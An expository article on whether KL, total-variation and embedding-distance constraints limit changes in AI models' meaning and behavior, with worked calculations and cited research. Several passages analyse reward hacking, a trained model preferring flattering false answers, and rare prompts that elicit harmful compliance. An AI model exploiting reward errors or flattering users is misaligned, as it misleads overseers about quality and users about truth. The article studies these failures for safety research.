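# Do closeness constraints in output or latent space bound semantic drift?

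## What closeness constraints are and what semantic drift means

A closeness constraint is a rule that keeps an AI model, its output or its internal state within some measured distance of a reference. Developers use such rules to change a system without changing it too much. For example, they may train a chatbot to please its users while penalizing it for straying from the version they began with, or alter a photograph while capping the change to each pixel. Semantic drift is a change in what an output means or in how a model behaves, as judged by people or measured by a task with known answers or a stated behavioral test. Distance and meaning are different things, so whether any given constraint also limits semantic drift is an open question.

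Adding one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving its embedding, a vector that represents the text, close to the original. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the claim that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity with its negation, that it may not help, in nine embedding models. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, the pair scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A true paraphrase of the first claim, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", scored lower than the negation in eight models and tied with it in the other. A rule requiring a similarity of at least 0.93 would therefore accept the negation under all nine models and reject the paraphrase under six.

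### How a language model works and how training changes it

A language model is a program that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and computes the probabilities for the next one. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

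A language model's neural network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and transforms these vectors layer by layer into probabilities. The vectors at the inner layers are the model's activations, and the space they lie in is its latent space. The network's weights, often many billions of adjustable numbers, determine how it transforms the vectors. The weights stay fixed while the model answers a question, but the activations differ with every text.

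Training adjusts the model's weights. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses, and each adjustment raises the probability of the tokens in those responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. In mathematics, a program can check the answer and award the score, or reward. For qualities no program can check, such as tact, developers often train another network, a reward model, to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Its score is called a proxy reward because training maximizes it in place of what people want.

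A model uses the same weights for every topic, so an adjustment that improves its answers to one sort of question can also change its answers to questions that weren't part of the training. This is a large part of why developers want to keep a model close to a version they trust. They can measure closeness in the output probabilities, in the output itself (the words of a text, the pixels of an image) or in the activations.

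### Distances between probabilities

For probabilities the usual measure is the KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these training methods, defines it as

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P is the trained model, Q is the reference model (usually the model before the training in question), and the sum runs over all possible outputs x. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and the trained model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

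Exchanging P and Q gives 0.51 nats. This asymmetry is one reason why the KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. Averaging over the trained model's outputs heavily penalizes outputs that the reference model would almost never give, but only lightly penalizes the loss of outputs that the reference model gave often. In the example, a trained model that has stopped answering "no" altogether is only 0.69 nats from the reference model, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite.

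Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so in practice software samples answers from the trained model and averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. The log ratio for an answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so a KL budget, meaning a hard upper limit on the divergence, is ambiguous unless it is defined as per token or per output. For example, 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token answer.

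The total variation distance is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

In the yes-or-no example, the total variation distance (TV) is ½ · (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. TV is the same if P and Q are swapped, and it never exceeds 1. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that TV² is at most half the KL divergence. In the example, TV² is 0.16 and half the KL divergence is 0.18. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small TV, but finding what it implies for one rare event takes a further calculation.

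Neither formula has a term for meaning; x is only a label in both. If the reference model's two answers had been "yes" and "yeah", the same shift from 0.5 to 0.9 would have produced the same 0.37 nats and the same 0.4, with no change in meaning.

### Distances between vectors

Images, activations and sentence embeddings are all lists of numbers, and a norm measures the size of the change δ from an old list to a new one. Three norms are in common use:

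- L0 counts the changed entries: ‖δ‖₀ = the number of i with δᵢ ≠ 0
- L2 is ordinary length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)
- L-infinity is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

For the change δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4), the L0, L2 and L-infinity values are 2, 0.5 and 0.4. The choice of norm matters because each bound allows changes that another forbids. In a grayscale image of a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, an L0 limit of 1 allows only one pixel to change, but that pixel can go from black to white. An L-infinity limit of 0.01 forbids that change but allows every pixel to shift by 0.01. This faint shift has an L2 length of 10, ten times that of the single-pixel change. For text, the closest equivalent of L0 is the number of changed words. Deleting a "not" changes only one word but can reverse a sentence's meaning.

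Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖₂ · ‖b‖₂)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, although the L2 distance between them is 5.

A high cosine between sentence embeddings mostly indicates a shared topic. Cao observes that even the scale people use to rate sentence similarity for the standard benchmarks is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. Negation is even harder to detect in a long sentence, because one word is a small part of it. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.96 between two long sentences about a grant program that differ only in the words "very well". Negating one of the two raises the cosine to 0.98. For images, researchers have also built learned perceptual metrics, which are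 distances fitted to human judgments of similarity.

### Limits, penalties and moving references

Any of these distances can serve as a hard limit, so that training or editing must stop at the boundary. More often, reinforcement learning of language models uses a penalty, and maximizes

reward − β · KL(trained model‖reference model)

where β sets the price of each nat. At β = 0.1 a move of 20 nats costs 2 points of reward, so the move pays whenever it earns 3. If training leaves this combined score no lower than it was at the start, the final divergence can be at most the gain in reward divided by β. That is a ceiling only if the reward has one.

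Some developers have instead aimed for a particular distance. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes how the first work to train language models on human feedback set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β by at most 2 percent per step, raising it when the model was too far from the reference and lowering it when the model was too close. Developers now tend to use a small fixed β or none.

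A constraint can also limit either the average difference between two models or the worst case. The KL divergence is an average over outputs, and training usually averages it again over prompts. If a model matches its reference exactly on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and, on the last one, gives only answers that the reference would never give, the average total variation distance is 0.001, but the worst case is 1, the maximum. Qi and colleagues derive one guarantee for training that uses the average and another that uses the maximum over every partial text that could arise.

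Closeness constraints also differ in their reference. A penalty of the kind above ties the model to one fixed starting point. A trust region limits how far a single training update may move the model from the version that produced the data. Because this reference moves with the model, a hundred updates that each cover a total variation distance of 0.01 can add up to 1 if they all push in the same direction. The choice of reference matters in practice in 2026. Lambert reports that the developers of two large Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, dropped the KL penalty to a fixed reference but kept controls on drift from the version that generates the training data. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output tends to keep the model fairly near its starting point even without a penalty, though this tendency is weaker than a constraint.

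### Why developers want closeness

One reason to use closeness constraints is stability. During reinforcement learning, software estimates the effect of an update from answers that an earlier version of the model wrote, and the estimate is reliable only while the new version stays similar to the earlier one. Another reason is to preserve the pretrained model's fluency. Lambert lists what can happen when training pushes a model too hard toward a reward: repeated text, sudden switches of language, too many special characters, or readable mathematical reasoning that ends in a wildly wrong answer.

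Those symptoms often come from errors in a proxy reward. A reward model learns from a limited sample of replies, so it may mistakenly give high scores to replies unlike any in that sample, and training then exploits those mistakes. Keeping the trained model near the reference keeps most of its replies similar to those the reward model learned from. With images, the aim is usually to make changes imperceptible. Researchers who look for small changes that fool an image classifier limit how much the pixels can change so that a person will still see the same picture.

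When the motive is stability, a mathematical argument links the measured distance directly to reward, which is what developers care about in that case. The other motives need an extra assumption, that whatever is near the reference is also well written, correctly scored or unchanged in meaning. This may hold in one setting and fail in another.

### When a constraint bounds semantic drift

A closeness constraint bounds semantic drift if every change it permits leaves the relevant meaning or behavior intact. What is relevant depends on the use. For a picture of a handwritten digit, it is which digit a person reads, and for an assistant, it may be whether the advice is harmful. The definition covers every permitted change because a search can find bad changes even when they are rare. Training searches the permitted changes for those with the highest reward, and an attacker searches for those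 that do the most damage.

The test makes sense only if we measure drift with something other than the constrained distance. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compute "semantic drift" as the cosine distance between embeddings in *SAHOO*, a system for monitoring models that repeatedly revise their own work. This is reasonable as one warning signal among several, and they fit its weight to human labels and check the correctness of answers separately. But if cosine distance defined drift, any limit on it would bound drift by definition, and the reversed polar bear sentence would count as having hardly drifted. Counting changed words is a poor definition too. Wording-based measures flag harmless paraphrases, as *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) acknowledges, and they miss changes in meaning when the wording stays the same, such as when "yes" answers a different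 question.

A constraint that permits no change prevents every harmful change but makes training pointless, so a useful constraint must also permit the wanted changes. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that preventing harmful changes and permitting wanted ones can conflict when drift is defined as a KL divergence. They define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model, averaged over prompts, with the human distribution as P. They show that for every limit on this quantity, some looser limit allows a strictly higher expected reward on tasks with checkable answers. This happens because the highest-scoring model puts all its probability on the single most likely answer to each question, while human language gives every other answer at least a little probability, which makes the divergence between them infinite.

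Sullivan and Koller's definition counts some plain improvements as drift. If people answer a question correctly 90 percent of the time, a model that improves from 90 to 99 percent has moved about 0.14 nats away from human language, though few people would say that any meaning had changed. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept the familiar faulty reasoning but then gave correct answers would no longer mean by that reasoning what people mean by it. That is a fair point about hard problems, but it doesn't address easy ones. The theorem also doesn't show how much reward a model loses under a given limit in practice, and for some tasks the loss may be small.

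## What a divergence bound guarantees about a single behavior

A limit on the KL divergence also limits meaningful behaviors, even though the divergence has no term for meaning. Suppose the reference model has probability q of some behavior that a reader could recognize in its output, such as giving instructions for building a weapon. For any such behavior, a limit on the divergence sets an upper bound on p, the probability that the trained model does the same. This bound depends on q, on the size of the limit and, for rare behaviors, strongly on which divergence the developer chose.

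### The two-outcome inequality

Sort all possible outputs into two groups, those that show the behavior and those that don't. The KL divergence then splits exactly into three parts:

KL = [ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] + p · KL(inside the group) + (1 − p) · KL(outside it)

The bracket is the divergence we would get if each model had only two outputs, "does it" and "doesn't". The other two terms measure how the trained model has changed its choices within each group, for example by preferring one wording of the instructions to another. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the bracket can't be larger than the whole. If the whole is at most K, then

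p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K

This is a case of the data processing inequality, which says that sorting outputs into coarser groups never increases the divergence. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a paper on AI advice to organizations, uses it to extend a limit on a model's text to the actions that the text recommends. Any grouping works if it depends only on the output, including one made by a human judge. No tighter bound is possible without further information, because a trained model reaches the limit exactly if it makes the whole group more likely but keeps the proportions within each group the same.

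At p = 1 the second term vanishes and the first is ln(1/q), so making a behavior certain requires a divergence of ln(1/q) nats. That is 0.69 nats for a behavior the reference model shows half the time, 6.9 nats for one it shows once in a thousand times, and 13.8 nats for one it shows once in a million.

If q = 0, the KL divergence is infinite for any p above zero, so a finite divergence keeps impossible outcomes impossible. As Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, this guarantee is of little use for language models. Their last step, the softmax function, gives every allowed text a positive probability. Only texts that the software rules out, such as those with a blocked token, have zero probability.

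### One event in a million under four limits

Suppose that the reference model shows a behavior in one of every million answers and that the developer allows 1 nat of KL divergence. Substituting p = 0.095 into the inequality gives 0.095 · ln(95,000) + 0.905 · ln(0.905), or 1.089 − 0.090 = 0.999, which is just under the limit. The behavior could therefore rise from one in a million answers to about 9.5 percent of them.

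Other measures set different limits on how much a behavior's probability can rise. A total variation distance of 0.1 allows any event to gain up to 0.1 in probability. The chi-squared divergence, Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x), divides each squared change in probability by the reference probability. A ratio cap prevents the trained model from making any output more than a fixed number of times as likely as before.

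| Limit | Ceiling on p | q = one in a million | q = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1 nat | the two-outcome inequality | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Total variation distance of 0.1 | q + 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | q + √(q(1 − q)) | 0.1% | 0.0032% |
| Ratio cap of e (about 2.72) | e · q | 0.00027% | 0.00000027% |

We can choose the size of each limit, but not how its ceiling changes as the behavior becomes rarer. When the behavior becomes a thousand times rarer, the ratio cap's ceiling falls by a factor of a thousand and the chi-squared ceiling by a factor of about 32. The KL ceiling falls by less than half, and the total variation ceiling barely changes.

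Suppose the probability of the one-in-a-million behavior rises to 10 percent. The total variation distance is 0.1, since it counts only the probability that has moved. The KL divergence is 1.06 nats, because it weights the moved probability by the logarithm of the ratio p/q, and the logarithm of 100,000 is only 11.5. The chi-squared divergence weights it by the ratio itself and comes to about 10,000. A ratio cap limits only the multiple, so it would have to be 100,000 to allow this change. For rare harms the multiple is usually what matters, and it enters the KL divergence only through its logarithm.

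The stricter limits imply the looser ones. A ratio cap of e keeps the KL divergence at or below 1 nat, because no log ratio can exceed 1, and a chi-squared divergence of 1 keeps it at or below ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A limit on KL divergence, however, bounds neither the ratio nor the chi-squared divergence. A total variation distance of 0.1 is compatible with an infinite KL divergence. The order of the models in the KL divergence also matters. If the average were over the reference model's outputs, a limit of 1 nat would allow the one-in-a-million behavior to reach 63 percent.

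Some procedures impose a ratio cap automatically. In best-of-n sampling, software draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than n times as likely, because at least one of the n draws has to produce it. The KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, a bound that Wahi takes from earlier work. For n = 100, that is 3.6 nats. A KL limit of 3.6 nats would let the one-in-a-million behavior reach 31 percent, but best-of-100 sampling can't raise it above 0.01 percent. Procedures with the same divergence can therefore carry very different risks, and someone who knows only the divergence has to assume the worst case.

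One advantage of the logarithm is that a rough estimate of q is enough. If a tester sees no case of the behavior in a million samples, q could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95 percent confidence. Raising q from one in a million to three in a million lifts the ceiling only from 9.5 to 10.5 percent under a budget of 1 nat, whereas it would triple the ceiling under a ratio cap.

For very small budgets, the KL ceiling has the same form as the chi-squared ceiling, but a KL budget of B allows as much change as a chi-squared limit of 2B. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) shows that a small budget B acts like a norm bound of about √(2B) on the changes in log-probability, with each output weighted by its probability. It follows that the probability of an event that starts at q changes by at most about √(2B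 · q(1 − q)). A behavior with a probability of 1 percent could rise to about 1.14 percent under a budget of 0.0001 nats. The approximation fails when a behavior becomes many times more likely. For the one-in-a-million behavior and a budget of 0.02 nats, it gives a ceiling of 0.02 percent, whereas the exact inequality allows 0.29 percent.

### Pinsker's inequality and the errors of an evaluator

Often nobody knows q, or the question is about an average score and not about one event. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit that holds for all events at once:

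|p − q| ≤ TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Pinsker's inequality is almost exact for events near even odds. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, it allows a probability of 0.5 to rise to 0.6, while the two-outcome inequality allows 0.5997. It is much looser for rare events. At the same divergence, it allows a one-in-a-million behavior to reach a probability of 10 percent, while the exact limit is 0.29 percent. At 2 nats or more, it allows any change.

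Wahi builds on it a bound for training against an imperfect evaluator, meaning whatever awards the score, whether a reward model, a program or another language model. Let the gap be the average score minus the average true quality of the answers, and let M be the width of the range in which the evaluator's errors lie. Then

change in the gap ≤ M · √(KL / 2)

If a quantity has a range of width M, its average differs between two distributions by at most M times their total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of their KL divergence. Two models that answer the same prompts can be treated as two distributions over prompt-answer pairs, and the KL divergence between those distributions is the mean, over prompts, of the KL divergence between the models' answer distributions.

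Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the evaluator is off by at most 0.05 in either direction, so M = 0.1. At 0.02 nats, the gap can grow by at most 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. If the average score has risen by 0.05, true quality must have risen by at least 0.04. Now suppose the evaluator can be completely wrong, so M = 2. At 2 nats, the bound is 2, which is the most the gap could grow anyway. At 10 nats, a budget used in an experiment described in a later section, the bound is 4.5, even though the gap still can't change by more than 2.

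With M = 2 the bound can't certify an improvement even at small divergences. The same 0.02 nats limits the rise in the score to 0.1, but the gap may grow by 0.2, so any rise in the score could accompany a fall in quality. The bound is useful when the evaluator's worst-case errors are small, which is hard to establish for a reward model applied to new kinds of text.

A larger divergence also doesn't imply a larger gap. Wahi's counterexample has three possible outputs, all worthless, and a reference model that gives each with probability 1/3. The evaluator wrongly awards the second output a full point. A model with probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 is 0.28 nats from the reference and has a gap of 0.15. A model with probabilities 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 is only 0.013 nats away but has a gap of 0.40, because it moved towards the evaluator's error while the first model moved away from it. How much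 damage optimization does within a given divergence depends on where the evaluator's errors are, which the next section covers.

### What an average over prompts can hide

A limit that applies only to the average divergence over prompts can leave behavior on a rare prompt practically unconstrained. For example, a mean of 0.01 nats allows a divergence of 100 nats on a prompt that makes up one in 10,000 of those in the average, if the models agree on all the others. With 100 nats, the trained model could be certain to do anything that the reference model does with a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10⁴³.

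A random sample of 1,000 prompts would miss the affected prompt about 90 percent of the time, and the estimated divergence would then be zero. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a similar example at the scale of a commercial product. If one prompt in a hundred million gets a chatbot to comply with a request it should refuse, an evaluation on a million prompts will probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts from users will include about a hundred.

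A bound on the average divergence still limits how many prompts can have a large divergence. If the mean is 0.01 nats, the divergence can exceed 1 nat on at most 1 percent of prompts, because otherwise those prompts alone would push the mean above 0.01. The two-outcome inequality also holds for all prompts together, so a behavior that the reference model shows in one answer in a million can rise to at most 0.16 percent of all answers. The average sets no useful limit for a single prompt or a small group of prompts.

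The same thing happens within one conversation. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studies agents that plan with a learned predictor of their environment, and examines how good the predictor is after a particular history (everything that has happened so far). Suppose the total divergence between the ideal and the learned predictor, averaged over histories, is at most K. After a history that has probability h under the distribution used for that average, the divergence from that point on can be as large as K/h, but no larger.

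Suwandi proves with a two-round example that the factor 1/h can't be removed. In the first round, the ideal and learned predictors both assign probability h to the signal 1. After a 1, the ideal predictor assigns probability 1 to 0 coming next, while the learned predictor assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome. After a 0, the two agree. The divergence after a 1 is 0.69 nats, but the total is 0.69 · h. For h = 1/1,000 the total is 0.0007 nats, yet the learned predictor still puts half its probability on the wrong outcome whenever the rare signal appears. For a chatbot, the rare signal might be an unusual opening by the user, and the two predictors might be the reference model and the trained model.

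These figures also hold only if prompts stay as common as they were when the developer measured the average. Suwandi shows that if no situation becomes more than c times as common, the mean divergence grows by at most a factor of c. An attacker who has found the one-in-10,000 prompt can make c as large as 10,000 by sending only that prompt. If some situations that now arise were missing from the measurement, no finite c exists. Suwandi then sets aside the situations that have become more than c times as common and lets δ be the probability of reaching one of them. The total variation distance under the new conditions is at most δ + √(c · K/2). With c = 100, K = 0.0002 nats and δ = 0.01, that comes to 0.11. An unfamiliar situation that almost never arises therefore weakens the overall guarantee only slightly, but the guarantee doesn't limit the divergence within that situation.

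### Small distances with a large gap in the tail

Some behaviors come in degrees, and the worst cases matter most. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of a risk score can be close overall without having similar extreme scores. This is true for closeness in KL divergence and in the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. However small both measures are, the gap in the tail can be arbitrarily large when the number of cases is large enough.

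Their construction starts with scores that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The highest of N such scores is typically around ln N, or 13.8 for a million. The second distribution is the same, except that a fraction 2/N of the scores come from a copy shifted upwards by ln N + D, where D is the desired gap. For N = 1,000,000 and D = 10, two scores in a million are at least 23.8. A score that high would occur about once in 22 billion draws from the original distribution. By Schwarzer and Niekum's formulas, the KL divergence between the two distributions is below 0.00004 nats and the Wasserstein distance is below 0.00005. Both measures are averages, so two scores in a million barely affect them, even when those scores are extreme.

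In the paper, the two distributions describe the inputs that a developer tests and those that users later send, but the same mathematics applies to a model before and after training. The paper also gives two conditions that do control the tail. If every event of the form "the score exceeds t" becomes at most ρ times as likely, at least for high values of t, then the new one-in-a-million score is no higher than the old score for one case in ρ million. Limiting the largest distance that any probability mass moves, rather than the average distance, also controls the tail. Developers can rarely verify either condition from samples, because samples seldom contain the relevant cases.

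### Addition over tokens

KL divergence adds up over tokens, so 1,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each total 10 nats. With a total of 10 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior can rise to 76 percent.

If 0.01 nats is only an average per token, all 10 nats can fall on a single token. That may be enough to change the answer, since the first word of a reply often decides whether the rest is a refusal or a set of instructions. A hard limit of 0.01 nats at every token prevents such a jump, because a first word with a probability of one in a million could rise to at most 0.16 percent.

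Even the hard limit allows small shifts in word choice to add up to a consistent bias across a whole text. For example, a long product review might have 1,000 places where the reference model is equally likely to choose a favorable or a neutral word. At 0.01 nats per choice, the trained model can choose the favorable word 57 percent of the time. The shift is hard to notice in any single choice, but more than half of the trained model's reviews will contain at least 570 favorable words. The reference model writes such a review about five times in a million.

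A KL budget for the whole output limits this slant, and the limit becomes stricter per token as the text gets longer. A budget of 10 nats allows an average of 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens but only 0.001 over 10,000. A per-token budget instead gives the model more room to change the overall message the more it writes.

### The budget needed to reverse a strongly held answer

When the reference model already behaves well with high probability and the budget is small, the two-outcome inequality becomes a real protection. Park calculates how much divergence it takes to reverse a choice between two options. If the reference model picks its preferred option with probability r, the other option can become the more likely one only if the budget is at least

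½ · ln(0.5/r) + ½ · ln(0.5/(1 − r)) = −½ · ln(4r(1 − r))

This comes to 0.51 nats for r = 0.9, 1.61 nats for r = 0.99 and 2.76 nats for r = 0.999. Each additional 9 in r adds about 1.15 nats. An answer that the reference model gives all but one time in a million takes 6.2 nats to reverse.

Smaller budgets limit how far the probability of the preferred answer can fall. With 1 nat, an answer at 99 percent can fall to 64 percent, so it remains the usual answer but is no longer reliable. With 0.1 nats, an answer at 99.9 percent stays above 96 percent. These limits hold for every prompt if the budget applies to each one, but a budget on the average over prompts limits only the average, so the answer to a single prompt can fall further.

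The inequality limits changes to bad answers as well as good ones. Park treats a vendor's training of a model as setting a KL budget around its default recommendations, and observes that the same budget governs both safety and flexibility. An organization in an unusual situation may have a sound reason to prefer the option that the model normally rejects. If the model recommends the cautious option 99.9 percent of the time by default and the budget is 0.1 nats, it would still recommend the cautious option to that organization at least 96 percent of the time.

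## The KL penalty against a reward model with large errors

A KL penalty depends only on probabilities, so it is the same whether an output's high score is deserved or mistaken. If the proxy reward is too high for some outputs, the penalty can limit how far training moves toward them, but it can't redirect training toward better ones. How much it protects depends on how large the errors are and how rarely the reference model produces those outputs.

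### The optimum of penalized training

For a given prompt, let r(x) be the proxy reward of output x, and let P and Q be the trained and reference models. Training maximizes the average of r under P, minus β · KL(P‖Q). To find the best possible P, define

P*(x) = Q(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of Q(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β · ln(P*(x)/Q(x)) + β · ln Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

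β · ln Z − β · KL(P‖P*)

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second is zero only when P = P*, so P* is the optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They also use it to explain how the penalty preserves variety and fluency. Every answer that the reference model could give keeps some probability, whereas without the penalty the best model would give its single highest-scoring answer every time.

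Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another gives

P*(x₁)/P*(x₂) = Q(x₁)/Q(x₂) · exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β)

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO*, a paper on training image generators, that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability at the optimum depends only on the proxy reward. Suppose a flattering false answer and an honest one are equally likely under the reference model, and the reward model mistakenly scores the false one half a point higher. At β = 0.1, the optimum makes the false answer e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as the honest one. The honest answer would remain more likely only if the reference model favored it by more than 148 to 1. When two answers have the same score, the optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between them, so a good answer that was much rarer than the other remains much rarer.

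### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when language models are heavily optimized against a flawed reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" score instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized language models against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

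The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as reward overoptimization. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and with a and b as constants fitted to the data, these curves matched the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence in nats. The second returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to 10 nats. Larger proxy models and more labels gave higher gold scores, but a larger language model peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one.

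Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score followed the same curve against divergence but leveled off earlier, so the penalty acted like early stopping. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so the right KL budget can differ between the two methods.

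Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment methods, which train the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the reinforcement learning curve also described these methods. That curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

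Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Making each answer more likely by a factor proportional to exp(t · quality) raises the mean by tσ² and costs t²σ²/2 nats. K nats can therefore buy a gain of at most σ√(2K), which explains the square root in the earlier curves. They also prove that M comparisons can't support a gain of more than

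σ · √(2 · ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. This suggests a budget of about ln(pM) nats, since any further divergence mostly gives training room to exploit errors. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, that is 8 nats, and ten times as much data would add only 2.3.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. The square root of ln M explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in that score, although ln M itself did almost as well in several settings. They imitated KL-penalized training by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt rather than training a language model, so the rule still needs a test under actual reinforcement learning.

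### Heavy-tailed errors

That argument depends on the bell curve, which makes extremely good answers so rare that reaching them takes many nats. Errors in a reward model may be distributed differently. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and proves that the effect of a KL constraint depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, as it does for financial returns. The bell curve is light-tailed.

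If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any KL divergence above zero, some model exceeds the target while staying within that divergence. The proof uses a model that raises the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This raises the mean reward by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of the outputs now score at least t. If q is the original probability of such scores, the KL divergence is about (c/t) · ln(1/q) nats. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. With a normal distribution, ln(1/q) grows like t², so the divergence increases with the threshold.

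Kwa and colleagues also prove that a tiny divergence can change the mean of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. If true quality is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, a model can therefore have an enormous proxy reward and be no better than the reference model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the same situation, Z is infinite at every β, so the formula for the optimum doesn't apply and the penalized objective has no maximum, however strict the penalty.

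The true quality of the optimum provably rises without limit as the penalty weakens if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Outputs with quality between −1 and 1 have errors with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from the outputs with errors, so even the strictest selection yields an average quality of no more than 1.

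### A reward gain of 1,000 for 0.02 nats

Suppose that the reference model writes certain garbled texts with a total probability of 10⁻¹². The reward model scores them at one million by mistake and gives ordinary answers about zero. If the trained model writes garbled texts 0.1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, the KL divergence is

0.001 · ln(10⁹) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats

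The mean proxy reward has risen by about 1,000, but none of that gain reflects true quality. Average behavior has hardly changed. The total variation distance is 0.001, and 999 of every 1,000 answers come from the same distribution as before. A KL limit of 0.02 nats per output has therefore limited semantic drift here, but a developer who judged progress by the reward would be badly misled. The garbled texts also account for all of the KL divergence the limit allows. On the bell curve above, the same 0.02 nats could have improved true quality by 0.2 standard deviations.

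A penalty gives less protection than a hard limit in this example. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the first 0.02 nats is 0.002 points of reward, so moving further still increases the objective. Moving all the probability to garbled texts takes 27.6 nats, which incurs a penalty of 2.8 points but raises the reward by a million. By the formula for P*, the garbled texts would make up half of all outputs at a β of about 36,000 and nearly all of them at any ordinary β.

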